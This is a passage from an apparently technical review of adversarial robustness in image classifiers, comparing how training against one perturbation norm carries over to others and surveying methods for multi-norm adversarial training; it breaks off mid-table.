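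c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

where c and f have the same roles as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. With β = 0, EAD is Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, and a larger β concentrates the change on fewer pixels. They made the examples on three undefended networks and passed them to the defended one. To help the examples transfer, they required the wrong class to win by a set margin on the undefended networks, which also made the changes larger. The table shows results for 1,000 test images, with sizes averaged over the successful examples.

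| Attack | Success rate | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, margin 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, margin 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, margin 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

At a margin of 30, EAD fooled the network almost as often as PGD did, with about an eighth of the total change. Sharma and Chen also found that EAD's examples looked less distorted than PGD examples with a similar ℓ∞ size, and concluded that ℓ∞ alone is a poor measure of visual distortion.

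The changes are still large. The pixel values of an average MNIST digit add up to about 100, so a change with an ℓ1 size of 34 is about a third of that total. Sharma and Chen set no limit on ℓ1 size and didn't measure how small a change would fool an ordinary network. Their experiment therefore shows that the network's ℓ∞ robustness doesn't extend to large sparse changes, but it doesn't show whether the defence made the network more vulnerable to them.

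Training with a larger ℓ∞ budget would not have solved the problem. EAD changes some pixels by almost 1, but when Sharma and Chen retrained the network with a budget of only 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35% even on unmodified images. That is exactly the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so the network had evidently stopped learning and was labelling every image a 1.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) ran many attacks on each image and kept the smallest change that fooled the network. Several of these attacks use only the network's final decision. One of them, the new Pointwise Attack, adds black and white specks until the network misclassifies the image, then resets the changed pixels one at a time wherever the image stays misclassified. It stops when it can't reset any more, which leaves few pixels changed and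 so a small ℓ0 size.

They found that the defended network could be fooled by ℓ2 and ℓ0 changes as small as those needed to fool undefended networks. This suggests that ℓ∞ training did not protect the network in the other two norms. The evidence is much stronger than the EAD result because the comparison uses the smallest changes that succeed and includes undefended networks.

Schott and colleagues also pointed out that rounding each pixel to black or white gives similar ℓ∞ robustness on MNIST. Nearly all the pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding at 0.5 undoes a change of 0.3. Rounding does nothing against an attacker who turns a few black pixels white.

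### Training on each norm in turn

Tramèr and Boneh trained three networks with the same architecture on MNIST, one each against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. They tested each network on 1,000 images with several attacks per norm, including gradient-free ones, and counted it as robust on an image in a given norm only if every attack in that norm failed.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ1, ε = 10 | ℓ2, ε = 2 |
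|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| Against ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Against ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| Against ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

The ℓ∞-trained network is about as robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks as the ordinary one. Its ℓ1 score is 0.3 points lower, but that is only three images out of 1,000, far too few to show that the training did any harm. Training against ℓ1 attacks considerably improves robustness to ℓ2 attacks, and training against ℓ2 attacks improves robustness to ℓ1 attacks even more. Neither noticeably improves robustness to ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3.

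Like Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, Tramèr and Boneh think it somewhat unfair to call the ℓ∞-trained network's weakness in other norms overfitting.

### How threshold filters stop one attack and hide another

The combined scores in the table include attacks with very different results, so the next table shows one gradient-based and one gradient-free attack separately for each norm. The gradient-based ℓ1 attack is SLIDE. Ordinary ℓ1 PGD changes only one pixel per step, so Tramèr and Boneh designed SLIDE to change all the pixels with the largest gradients at once. The Boundary Attack searches for small ℓ2 changes without using gradients.

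| Attack | Uses gradients | Ordinary network | ℓ∞-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIDE, ℓ1 | Yes | 13.0% | 66.9% |
| Pointwise Attack, ℓ1 | No | 72.1% | 15.0% |
| All ℓ1 attacks together | | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | Yes | 11.0% | 78.1% |
| Boundary Attack, ℓ2 | No | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| All ℓ2 attacks together | | 8.5% | 11.3% |

ℓ∞ training appears to greatly improve ℓ1 robustness when tested with SLIDE alone and to destroy it when tested with the Pointwise Attack alone, but it makes almost no difference when all the attacks are combined. Under the gradient-based attacks, the ℓ∞-trained network even appears more robust in ℓ2 than the ℓ2-trained one (78.1% to 74.7% under PGD).

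Tramèr and Boneh traced the disagreement to the network's first layer. Most of its filters have very small weights, but three have a single large weight and act as thresholds on individual pixels. In the network that Mądry and colleagues released, one of these filters is approximately

max(0, 0.6 · (x − 0.3))

where x is the pixel's value. A black pixel gives 0. If an attacker raises it to 0.3, the filter still gives 0, so the attack never gets past this filter. At 0.5 the output is 0.12, and at 1 it is 0.42. Another filter has its threshold at 0.7, the lowest value to which an ℓ∞ attacker can bring a white pixel.

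An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push individual pixels past the filter's threshold of 0.3. An ℓ1 budget of 10 can raise 33 black pixels to 0.3, and an ℓ2 budget of 2 can raise 44. The attacker can instead raise fewer pixels much further. But the filter's slope is zero below 0.3, so the gradient is almost no help in choosing which pixels to change. A gradient-free attack tries large changes directly and checks which ones work.

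This also explains why ℓ∞ PGD gives reliable results on the same network. Within its budget, black pixels stay below the lower threshold and white pixels stay at or above the upper one, so the filters don't switch on or off and the loss stays smooth. An earlier explanation was that the network's gradients were unusually small, but Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients would have hindered ℓ∞ attacks too.

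This network's loss is nearly flat around an image and then jumps like a step, so it is a real case where the quadratic bound would place the boundary too far away.

### On CIFAR-10, some robustness carries over

Threshold filters work on MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white. Photographs have many intermediate values, and Tramèr and Boneh's results on CIFAR-10 look quite different from those on MNIST. They used a wide ResNet, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 (half the usual budget) and an ℓ1 budget of 2,000/255 (about 7.8).

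| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Against ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |

The last column gives the percentage of images that withstand both kinds of attack. For the ℓ∞-trained network, adding ℓ1 attacks cuts accuracy from 71.0% to 16.4%. The drop is large, but the ordinary network's accuracy falls to zero, so ℓ∞ training still helped a little in ℓ1. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, since the gradient-based SLIDE attack cut accuracy to 19.4%, while the gradient-free Pointwise Attack cut it only to 52.7%.

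The ℓ1-trained network is an exception. It keeps 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks it wasn't trained on, three quarters of what direct ℓ∞ training achieves. The ℓ1 budget doesn't cover these attacks, because changing all 3,072 values by 4/255 has an ℓ1 size of 48, six times the budget. The network must therefore have learned something that also works against changes outside its training.

The way SLIDE works during training may be part of the reason. Tramèr and Boneh varied the share of values that each step could change from 0.5% to 20%, or roughly 15 to 614 values, because the network overfit when the share was fixed. The network therefore trained on fairly spread-out changes as well as very sparse ones, although no experiment isolates the effect of this on ℓ∞ robustness.

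No norm describes rotations and shifts well, since moving an image by one pixel can change most of its values. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker rotate images by up to 30° and shift them by up to three pixels. Adding these attacks reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy from 71.0% to 8.7%. A network trained only on rotations and shifts had 0.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

In this experiment, ℓ∞ training did not make the CIFAR-10 network more vulnerable to rotations and shifts, but it did little to reduce the vulnerability. The ordinary network kept only 5.9% accuracy under rotations and shifts alone, less than the 8.7% that the ℓ∞-trained network kept under both types of attack. Earlier work had found cases in which ℓ∞ training did increase this vulnerability, and the theory allows for it.

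### When more training in one direction does harm

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found clearer signs of harm in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested them with 32 attacks of five types, each at six or seven sizes. Three types limited the size of the change to the image in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. The fourth limited changes to the coefficients that JPEG compression uses to store an image, and the fifth was elastic deformation, which warps the image smoothly by shifting its pixels.

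Robustness to elastic deformation carried over poorly to other types of attack. Training on large deformations generally improved accuracy against large deformations but lowered it against all the other types. The pattern appeared across a range of deformation sizes, so an unlucky choice of one size can't explain it. But Kang and colleagues describe it as an effect of training on larger deformations, which doesn't by itself show that the networks ended up less robust than an ordinarily trained one.

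They also found that training against ℓ2 attacks was in some ways a better choice than training against ℓ∞ attacks, because it gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks but higher accuracy against every other type. Transfer between attacks therefore depends on the direction, since ℓ∞ training gave up more accuracy against other attacks than ℓ2 training gave up against ℓ∞.

All these accuracies look better because each attack had to produce a particular wrong class, picked at random from 99, which is harder than producing any error.

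### Leading models under other norms in 2026

In 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested 30 published defences, 20 of them on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 images and a set of strong attacks for each norm. The next table averages their CIFAR-10 results by the norm used in training. It leaves out one model trained on several norms and one ℓ∞-trained model that had 0.0% accuracy under attack in all three norms shown.

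| Training | Models | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ1, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against ℓ∞ | 11 | 60.7% | 64.8% | 9.6% |
| Against ℓ2 | 4 | 37.8% | 73.6% | 33.6% |
| Against ℓ1 | 1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| Against ℓ0 | 2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.2% |

The ℓ∞-trained models remain robust in ℓ2 but lose about 51 points in ℓ1, where their accuracy under attack ranges from 4.4% to 15.4%. Seven years of progress in ℓ∞ robustness have not closed the gap that Tramèr and Boneh measured. The ℓ1-trained model again does much better outside its own norm. The two ℓ0-trained models rank first and fourth under sparse ℓ0 attacks but have almost no robustness in the other norms.

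These averages mix different architectures and training data. Two ResNet-18 networks from the same earlier work give a closer comparison. The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks is 57.4% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks and 4.4% under ℓ1 attacks, while the one trained against ℓ2 attacks is 44.0% accurate under ℓ∞ and 43.6% under ℓ1. Training against ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞ therefore lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by 13 points and raises ℓ1 accuracy by 39.

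Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks and didn't test an ordinary network. Gradient masking could make their scores too high, but it can't explain the low ℓ1 scores. Tramèr and Boneh's ordinary network scored 0.0% at a smaller ℓ1 budget, so the low scores are better explained by training that barely defended against ℓ1 attacks than by training that made the network more vulnerable to them.

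*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, reports a much smaller gap. Talluri tested ten ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and gives 23.5 points as the main result. The abstract describes this as the gap between average and worst-case robustness across norms. The body describes it as the mean drop from ℓ∞ to the worst norm, and puts the gap between average and worst at 11.2 points. It also gives 23.5 as the drop for the best-known model alone, which is unlikely to match the mean of all ten exactly.

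The method doesn't show which reading is correct, because Talluri lists ℓ1 budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 10 without stating which one the headline figure uses, and a small budget would produce a smaller drop. Like the other studies, the preprint finds that ℓ1 is the weak point of ℓ∞-trained models, but its figure for the size of the drop is not reliable enough to use.

### Why budgets in different norms are hard to compare

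The figures of 60.7% in ℓ∞ and 9.6% in ℓ1 come from two different attackers, and we have no common scale for comparing their strength. The table shows how large a perturbation within each of Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST budgets can be when measured in the other norms.

| Budget | Largest ℓ∞ size | Largest ℓ2 size | Largest ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 235 |
| ℓ2, 2 | 1 | 2 | 56 |
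| ℓ1, 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |

The ℓ∞ attacker can make changes four times as long in ℓ2 as the ℓ2 attacker can. This partly explains why ℓ2 training didn't help at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. At a smaller ℓ∞ budget, the same network might well have shown some benefit.

The budgets can affect which norm looks undefended. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, all eleven ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models included in the averages were weaker in ℓ1 than in ℓ2, while all ten ImageNet models, also trained against ℓ∞, were weaker in ℓ2 than in ℓ1.

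| Data set | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 budget as a share of the largest ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 budget as a share of the largest ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.7% | 64.8% | 9.6% | 29% | 12% |
| ImageNet | 43.4% | 14.0% | 20.3% | 49% | 1.7% |

The last two columns compare each budget with the size, in the same norm, of a change that alters every value by the full ℓ∞ budget. For ImageNet, with 150,528 values per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, that change has an ℓ2 size of 6.1 and an ℓ1 size of about 2,360. The customary ImageNet budgets are 3 in ℓ2 and 40 in ℓ1. Relative to the ℓ∞ budget, they allow larger ℓ2 changes than the CIFAR-10 budgets do, and much smaller ℓ1 changes. This difference would tend to produce the reversal, though it may not explain all of it, because the images and networks also differ.

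Even on ImageNet, the choice of budgets can't explain everything. Two of the models have nearly the same accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 45.3% and 46.1%, but under ℓ1 attacks one has 8.1% and the other 36.1%. Both faced the same budgets, so something else about the models or their training must matter. A designer who looked only at ℓ∞ accuracy couldn't tell them apart.

Testing with large perturbation budgets can also hide harm. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports how the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network falls under PGD as the ℓ∞ budget grows.

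| ℓ∞ budget | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 91.9% | 74.6% | 40.4% | 12.8% | 2.4% |

Even if ℓ1 training had made Tramèr and Boneh's network easier to fool with small ℓ∞ changes, their test at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 could not have detected it, because the ordinary network's accuracy at that budget was already 0.0%. Detecting such harm requires a budget at which the ordinary network still classifies many images correctly. This may be one reason why clear cases of a defence raising vulnerability are rarer than cases of a defence leaving a norm unprotected.

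A slightly different budget can also change which classifier is more robust within a single norm. Schott and colleagues built a classifier that learns to generate images of each digit and chooses the digit whose generator best reproduces the input. The version that first rounds pixels to black or white was less robust than the network of Mądry and colleagues at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 but would have been more robust at 0.35.

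### Ways to make the comparison fairer

Kang and colleagues recommend testing a range of budgets for every attack. At the smallest budget, a network trained against the attack should be about as accurate on unmodified images as one with ordinary training. At the largest, the attack should either substantially reduce the trained network's accuracy or distort images enough to confuse people. To show why the choice of range matters, they deliberately selected unequal ranges from their own results, which made the ℓ1 and elastic attacks seem stronger than they were.

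Scionis and colleagues measure the area under the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, so they don't have to choose a single budget. They divide this area by that of a hypothetical model that does as well on each image as the best defence in their collection. By this measure, the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 scores 70.7 in ℓ∞ and 24.2 in ℓ1, while the ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 scores 54.5 and 64.1, so the difference between the two networks doesn't depend on the customary budgets. One weakness of the measure is that the curve can extend to changes so large that they alter what the image shows.

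We can also measure how much of the gain from training against one norm a network gets by training against another. On MNIST, ℓ2 training raises accuracy under ℓ2 attack from 8.5% to 71.8%, a gain of 63.3 points. ℓ∞ training raises it by 2.8 points, or 4% of that gain. The same calculation for Tramèr and Boneh's other networks gives the following results.

| Data set | Trained against | Tested in | Share of the direct gain |
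|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | 4% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 0% |
| MNIST | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | 67% |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | 84% |
| MNIST | ℓ1 or ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 75% |

Both networks in each comparison face the same attack, so there is no need to equate an ℓ1 budget with an ℓ∞ one, although the shares would change if the budgets did. The shares suggest that an ℓ∞ defence is a poor substitute for an ℓ1 defence on both data sets, while how well an ℓ1 defence substitutes for an ℓ∞ defence depends heavily on the data.

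### Malware, where a change is all or nothing

Image attacks can alter a value slightly, but many malware detectors use yes-or-no features, such as whether an Android app requests a certain permission, so changing a feature always changes its value by 1. If an attacker changes k features, the total change measures k in ℓ0 and ℓ1, √k in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ budget below 1 therefore allows no changes, while a budget of 1 allows the attacker to change every feature.

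Spreading a linear detector's weight over many features usually makes it easier to fool with small changes to every feature. Yes-or-no features remove this weakness because they can't be changed by a small amount.

Some features are harder to change than others, a problem that remains from the PDF malware tests of Demontis and colleagues. Suppose a detector flags an app with a margin of 1. If its weights are all 0.1, the attacker has to change ten features. If it puts a weight of 1 on a single feature, one change is enough. But if that feature is a permission the malware can't work without, the attacker can't change it, while ten harmless additions may be easy to make. Even weights are the better choice when the defender doesn't know which features an attacker can change easily.

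## Training one classifier against several norms

Training against ℓ∞ changes leaves most networks vulnerable to sparse ones, so researchers train one network on several kinds of attack. They judge it by union accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every attack on the list. Combining separately trained networks is not enough, because an ensemble of two classifiers that each resist one kind of change may resist neither, as Tramèr and Boneh point out. Suppose an ensemble averages the probabilities from an ℓ∞-trained and an ℓ1-trained network. After a sparse change, the ℓ1-trained network still gives the true class a probability of 90%, but the ℓ∞-trained network gives it only 1%. The average is 45.5%, so with two classes the ensemble is wrong. A dense change can cause the same error with the roles swapped.

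### Training on the average or the worst attack

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two methods, both of which run one attack of each type on every training image. Average training minimises the mean of the resulting losses, and worst-attack training minimises only the largest. If the ℓ∞ attack raises the loss on an image to 0.4 and the ℓ1 attack raises it to 1.6, average training uses both examples, while worst-attack training uses only the ℓ1 example until its loss drops below that of the ℓ∞ example. Worst-attack training corresponds to an attacker who picks the most damaging method for each input. The computation needed for both methods grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

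Tramèr and Boneh measured the accuracy lost to joint training by comparing jointly trained networks with specialists, each trained against one attack type. If training against one type never interfered with another, a single network could match every specialist, and its union accuracy could reach the lowest specialist's score. On CIFAR-10, the specialists scored 71.0% in ℓ∞ and 66.2% in ℓ1, so the ceiling is 66.2%. The table gives union accuracies. The attack limits were an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, an ℓ1 budget of 2,000/255, rotations of 30° and shifts of three pixels.

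| Data set and attack types | Best specialist | Average training | Worst-attack training | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 53.1% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 8.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 0.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 91.4% |

Joint training beats every specialist but stops five to eight points below the ceiling.

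The ceiling assumes that the images that fail under one attack also fail under the other. This is nearly true for ℓ∞ and ℓ1. The worst-attack network averaged 64.1% accuracy over the two attacks and had a union accuracy of 61.1%, so 61% of the images withstood both attacks, 33% withstood neither and only 6% withstood exactly one. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

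### The failure on MNIST

Training against all three norms at once went much worse on MNIST. The weakest of the three networks trained against a single norm scored 71.8%, but the jointly trained network scored only about 52% when Tramèr and Boneh included gradient-free attacks. It had learned the same kind of threshold filters as the ℓ∞-trained network, so the gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training found few adversarial examples, and the training loss was misleadingly low.

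This solution even has a lower training loss. The ℓ∞ specialist had a lower loss under gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the networks trained directly on those attacks, but only those networks withstood stronger attacks. A better optimiser might therefore have produced a less robust network. Researchers had previously thought that training on a strong gradient-based attack such as PGD would prevent gradient masking.

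Tramèr and Boneh named two possible remedies, both of which require a lot of computation. One is to train on gradient-free attacks. The other is certified training, which calculates an upper limit on the loss within each norm's budget instead of running an attack, then trains the network to lower the largest limit. Gradient masking can't distort this calculation because it doesn't involve searching for an adversarial example.

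For a linear classifier, the limit on how far an attack can move the score is exact. With 100 weights of 0.1 and a margin of 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 can move the score by at most 0.5, and an ℓ1 budget of 4 can move it by at most 0.4. Both are less than the margin, so neither attack can succeed. Certified training would next reduce the ℓ∞ limit because it is larger. In a deep network the limits are much looser. Tramèr and Boneh noted that even for a single norm, certified defences guaranteed much less robustness than adversarial training seemed to achieve, and they expected the gap to widen with several norms.

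### Cheaper ways to cover three norms

Worst-attack training runs each attack to the end before comparing them. Multi steepest descent (MSD), which Maini, Wong and Kolter introduced in 2020, compares them at every step. From the current change δ, it computes three candidates:

δₚ = the point of the ℓp ball nearest to δ + (a step suited to ℓp), for p = 1, 2, ∞

At each step, the method keeps whichever candidate gives the highest loss and continues from there, so the search can switch between norms. Patil and colleagues report a union accuracy of 47% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.031 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. Training used 50 attack steps and took about ten times as long as fast single-norm training. They also report that with only five steps, both training time and accuracy fall to about those of ordinary PGD training.

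Croce and Hein's E-AT (2022) saves time by training only on the two extreme norms, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. It relies on the result that a linear classifier robust to ℓ1 changes of up to ε₁ and ℓ∞ changes of up to ε∞ is also robust to ℓ2 changes of up to √(ε₁ε∞). For each batch of images, E-AT runs one of the two attacks, more often the one the network is currently less robust to. It can also start from a network already robust in one norm and fine-tune it briefly.

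RAMP (Jiang and Singh, 2024) penalizes differences between the network's class scores for an image attacked under one norm and its scores for the same image attacked under another. Training with a separate loss for each norm does not require these scores to match.

Patil and colleagues kept ordinary ℓ∞ training and added random noise to the input. Their method, SNAP, concentrates the noise on the pixel values that an ℓ2 attack changes most. Every ten passes through the data, it runs that attack on a fifth of the training images and sets the noise variance of pixel value j to

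σⱼ² = P · aⱼ / (a₁ + … + a_d)

where aⱼ is the root-mean-square change that the attack makes to value j, and P is the total noise. If the attack changes one value three times as much as another, the noise on the first has three times the variance. Raising P buys robustness at the expense of clean accuracy. At test time, the classifier averages the network's outputs over many draws of the noise.

SNAP builds on the finding that the best attacks in different norms point in more similar directions after ℓ∞ training. On CIFAR-10, at the same budgets as MSD, four ℓ∞ training methods had union accuracies of roughly 15% to 20%. Adding SNAP raised each by 14 to 20 points and increased training time by about 10%. The results were still below MSD's 47%, but SNAP requires little enough computation to train on full ImageNet. With budgets of 2/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 72 in ℓ1, a ResNet-50 reached 32% union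 accuracy there and a ResNet-101 reached 35%. Randomised classifiers like SNAP's need careful testing, because testing with an attack that doesn't average its gradients over the noise will overstate the gain.

### How much the budgets decide

In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack and two sets of budgets. They also added their own method to RAMP. The ℓ1 budget is 12 throughout.

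| Budgets | Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 2/255, ℓ2 0.5 | E-AT | 87.2% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| | Tramèr and Boneh's method | 85.6% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| | RAMP | 86.3% | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| | RAMP with S2O | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 1.5 | E-AT | 83.5% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |
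| | Tramèr and Boneh's method | 74.6% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 35.6% |
| | RAMP | 74.4% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| | RAMP with S2O | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

In every row, union accuracy is within 0.1 points of accuracy in the weakest norm, so nearly every image that withstands the hardest attack also withstands the others. The hardest norm depends on the budgets, and is ℓ1 in the upper half of the table and ℓ2 in the lower half. Union accuracy is therefore mostly a measure of accuracy against the attack with the most generous budget. RAMP loses 22 points between the smaller budgets and the larger ones, far more than the difference between RAMP and any other method in the upper half.

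S2O itself adds 0.8 points at the smaller budgets and 0.4 at the larger, differences that could come from chance variation between training runs. The name is short for second-order statistics optimization. Jin and colleagues treat the network's weights as random variables and penalise the correlations between them, which they estimate from neuron outputs. "Second-order" refers to these correlations, not to curvature, which involves second derivatives with respect to the input.

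### A curve through weight space

Another recent method has "curve" in its name. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, start with two networks of the same design, one trained against ℓ1 attacks with weights θ₁ and the other against ℓ∞ attacks with weights θ₂. They join the two by a path:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ₂, with t between 0 and 1

In this technique, called mode connectivity, each value of t gives a complete network on the path between the first and second networks. If a weight is 1 in the first network and 3 in the second, and the same entry of ω is 4, that weight is 3 halfway along the path. Training changes only ω, using MSD on networks from random points on the path. The path bends through weight space while the input stays fixed, so its shape doesn't show how the loss or the decision boundary bends around an image.

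Networks near the two ends of the path keep more of their original robustness, while ℓ2 robustness peaks in between. Zhang and Wang combine four networks from the path in a mixture of experts, a network in which a small router picks one of several versions of a layer for each input. Among the networks whose accuracy in their weakest norm is within two points of the best on the path, they choose the best on clean images and the best in each norm. They copy the three layers that matter most for robustness from each network and share the rest.

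The next table compares the result with MSD and with ERMC, an earlier method that uses a single network from such a path. The budgets for CIFAR-100 are 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. For ImageNet-100 they are 4/255, 2 and 75, in the same order.

| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, union | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 54.72% | 15.21% | 69.90% | 35.84% |
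| ERMC | 55.65% | 15.86% | 67.22% | 37.52% |
| Robust CurveMoE | 58.34% | 18.23% | 73.58% | 39.65% |

These union accuracies come from AutoAttack, which doesn't target the router. Zhang and Wang also tried an ℓ∞ attack that steers the router towards the ℓ1 expert while fooling that expert. It cut accuracy to 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100. Since this attack stays within the ℓ∞ budget, the true union accuracy can't be higher than those figures. That removes the reported lead over both rivals on CIFAR-100 and leaves a lead of less than a percentage point over ERMC on ImageNet-100.

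Loosening the entry rule from two points to ten raised ℓ∞ accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet-100 from 41.96% to 47.53%, but lowered accuracy under the steering attack from 38.18% to 15.67%. The network looked more robust on the standard test although it had become much easier to fool.

### Attacks that combine two kinds of change

In a union of attack types, the attacker still uses only one type per input. Tramèr and Boneh also tested their worst-attack networks against an attacker who combines two types, using a fraction β of the budget for one and the rest for the other. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise, the attack updates the two changes in turn. For ℓ∞ noise and movement, it picks random rotations and shifts up to a fraction β of their limits, runs an ℓ∞ attack with the remaining budget on each moved image, and keeps the result that is worst for the classifier.

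| Data set and attack types | One type per image | Mixtures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |

Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations gained the attacker 3.1 points, or about 31 of the 1,000 test images. Tramèr and Boneh don't count this as a real gain, which is consistent with their proof that such mixtures add nothing against a linear classifier. But the network is only roughly linear near its inputs, so a small gain might be expected.

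Mixing ℓ∞ noise with movement, such as rotation, did far more damage, and a linear classifier doesn't protect against this mixture. Halving the ℓ∞ budget halves its effect on a linear score, but halving the angle of a rotation may not halve its effect. Suppose the score starts at 1, a 30° rotation lowers it by 0.9, and a 15° rotation lowers it by 0.7. If the full ℓ∞ budget also lowers it by 0.9, neither attack succeeds alone, but half of each lowers the score by 0.7 + 0.45 = 1.15, which takes it below 0 and makes the classifier err. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, on a version of their artificial distribution, the mixture is strictly stronger than either attack alone against any linear classifier whose weights are all positive and largest on the strong feature.

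### Attack types absent from training

E-AT never trains on ℓ2 attacks, so its ℓ2 scores show how far robustness in the two extreme norms carries over. At the larger budgets of Jin and colleagues, the linear rule covers ℓ2 changes of up to 0.61, well short of the budget of 1.5. E-AT reached only 25.5% in ℓ2 there, about ten points less than Tramèr and Boneh's method. But the rule is only a guide, because at the smaller budgets E-AT matched the other methods in ℓ2 even though the rule covers changes only up to 0.31, less than the budget of 0.5.

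Some researchers replace the list of norms with a broader definition of a small change. Laidlaw and colleagues, for instance, limited the attack by a measure of how different two images look. Patil and colleagues call the resulting robustness to unseen attacks impressive, but a ResNet-50 trained this way did worse against the union of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks than a smaller ResNet-18 trained with MSD.

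Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, measured how training on one attack affects robustness to others, across 21 attack types. They fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network on one attack after another, for three passes each, and recorded how robust accuracy changed. Three of the attacks were the usual ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The others included fog, snow, blur, elastic deformation and simulated JPEG damage, most from a set that Kang and colleagues assembled to test robustness to unforeseen attacks.

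Training on norm-limited attacks helped against most of the other types, but training on most of those other types reduced robustness to norm-limited attacks. The changes added up to −35.5 percentage points, which would be less than a tenth of a point per pair over 441 pairs of attacks, so gains and losses almost cancelled out. Each stage started from the previous stage's network, so the figures mix real incompatibility between attacks with forgetting. Fine-tuning on one attack that alters individual pixels even lowered accuracy against that same attack.

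In their analysis, the problem comes from changing the weights too much. They give a limit on how far the weights can safely move, which shrinks as the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian grows. This Hessian, too, is taken with respect to the weights, not the input.

They then fine-tuned one network against all 21 types, with budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. Their method, CAS, runs one attack per update and favours attacks if training on them has recently lowered the loss for their own type and for others. The scores are weighted averages in which the three norms together count for half.

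| Training on CIFAR-10 | Average robust accuracy | Average training time over three data sets |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ network before fine-tuning | 33.51% | |
| One attack per update, at random | 51.41% | 2,387 seconds |
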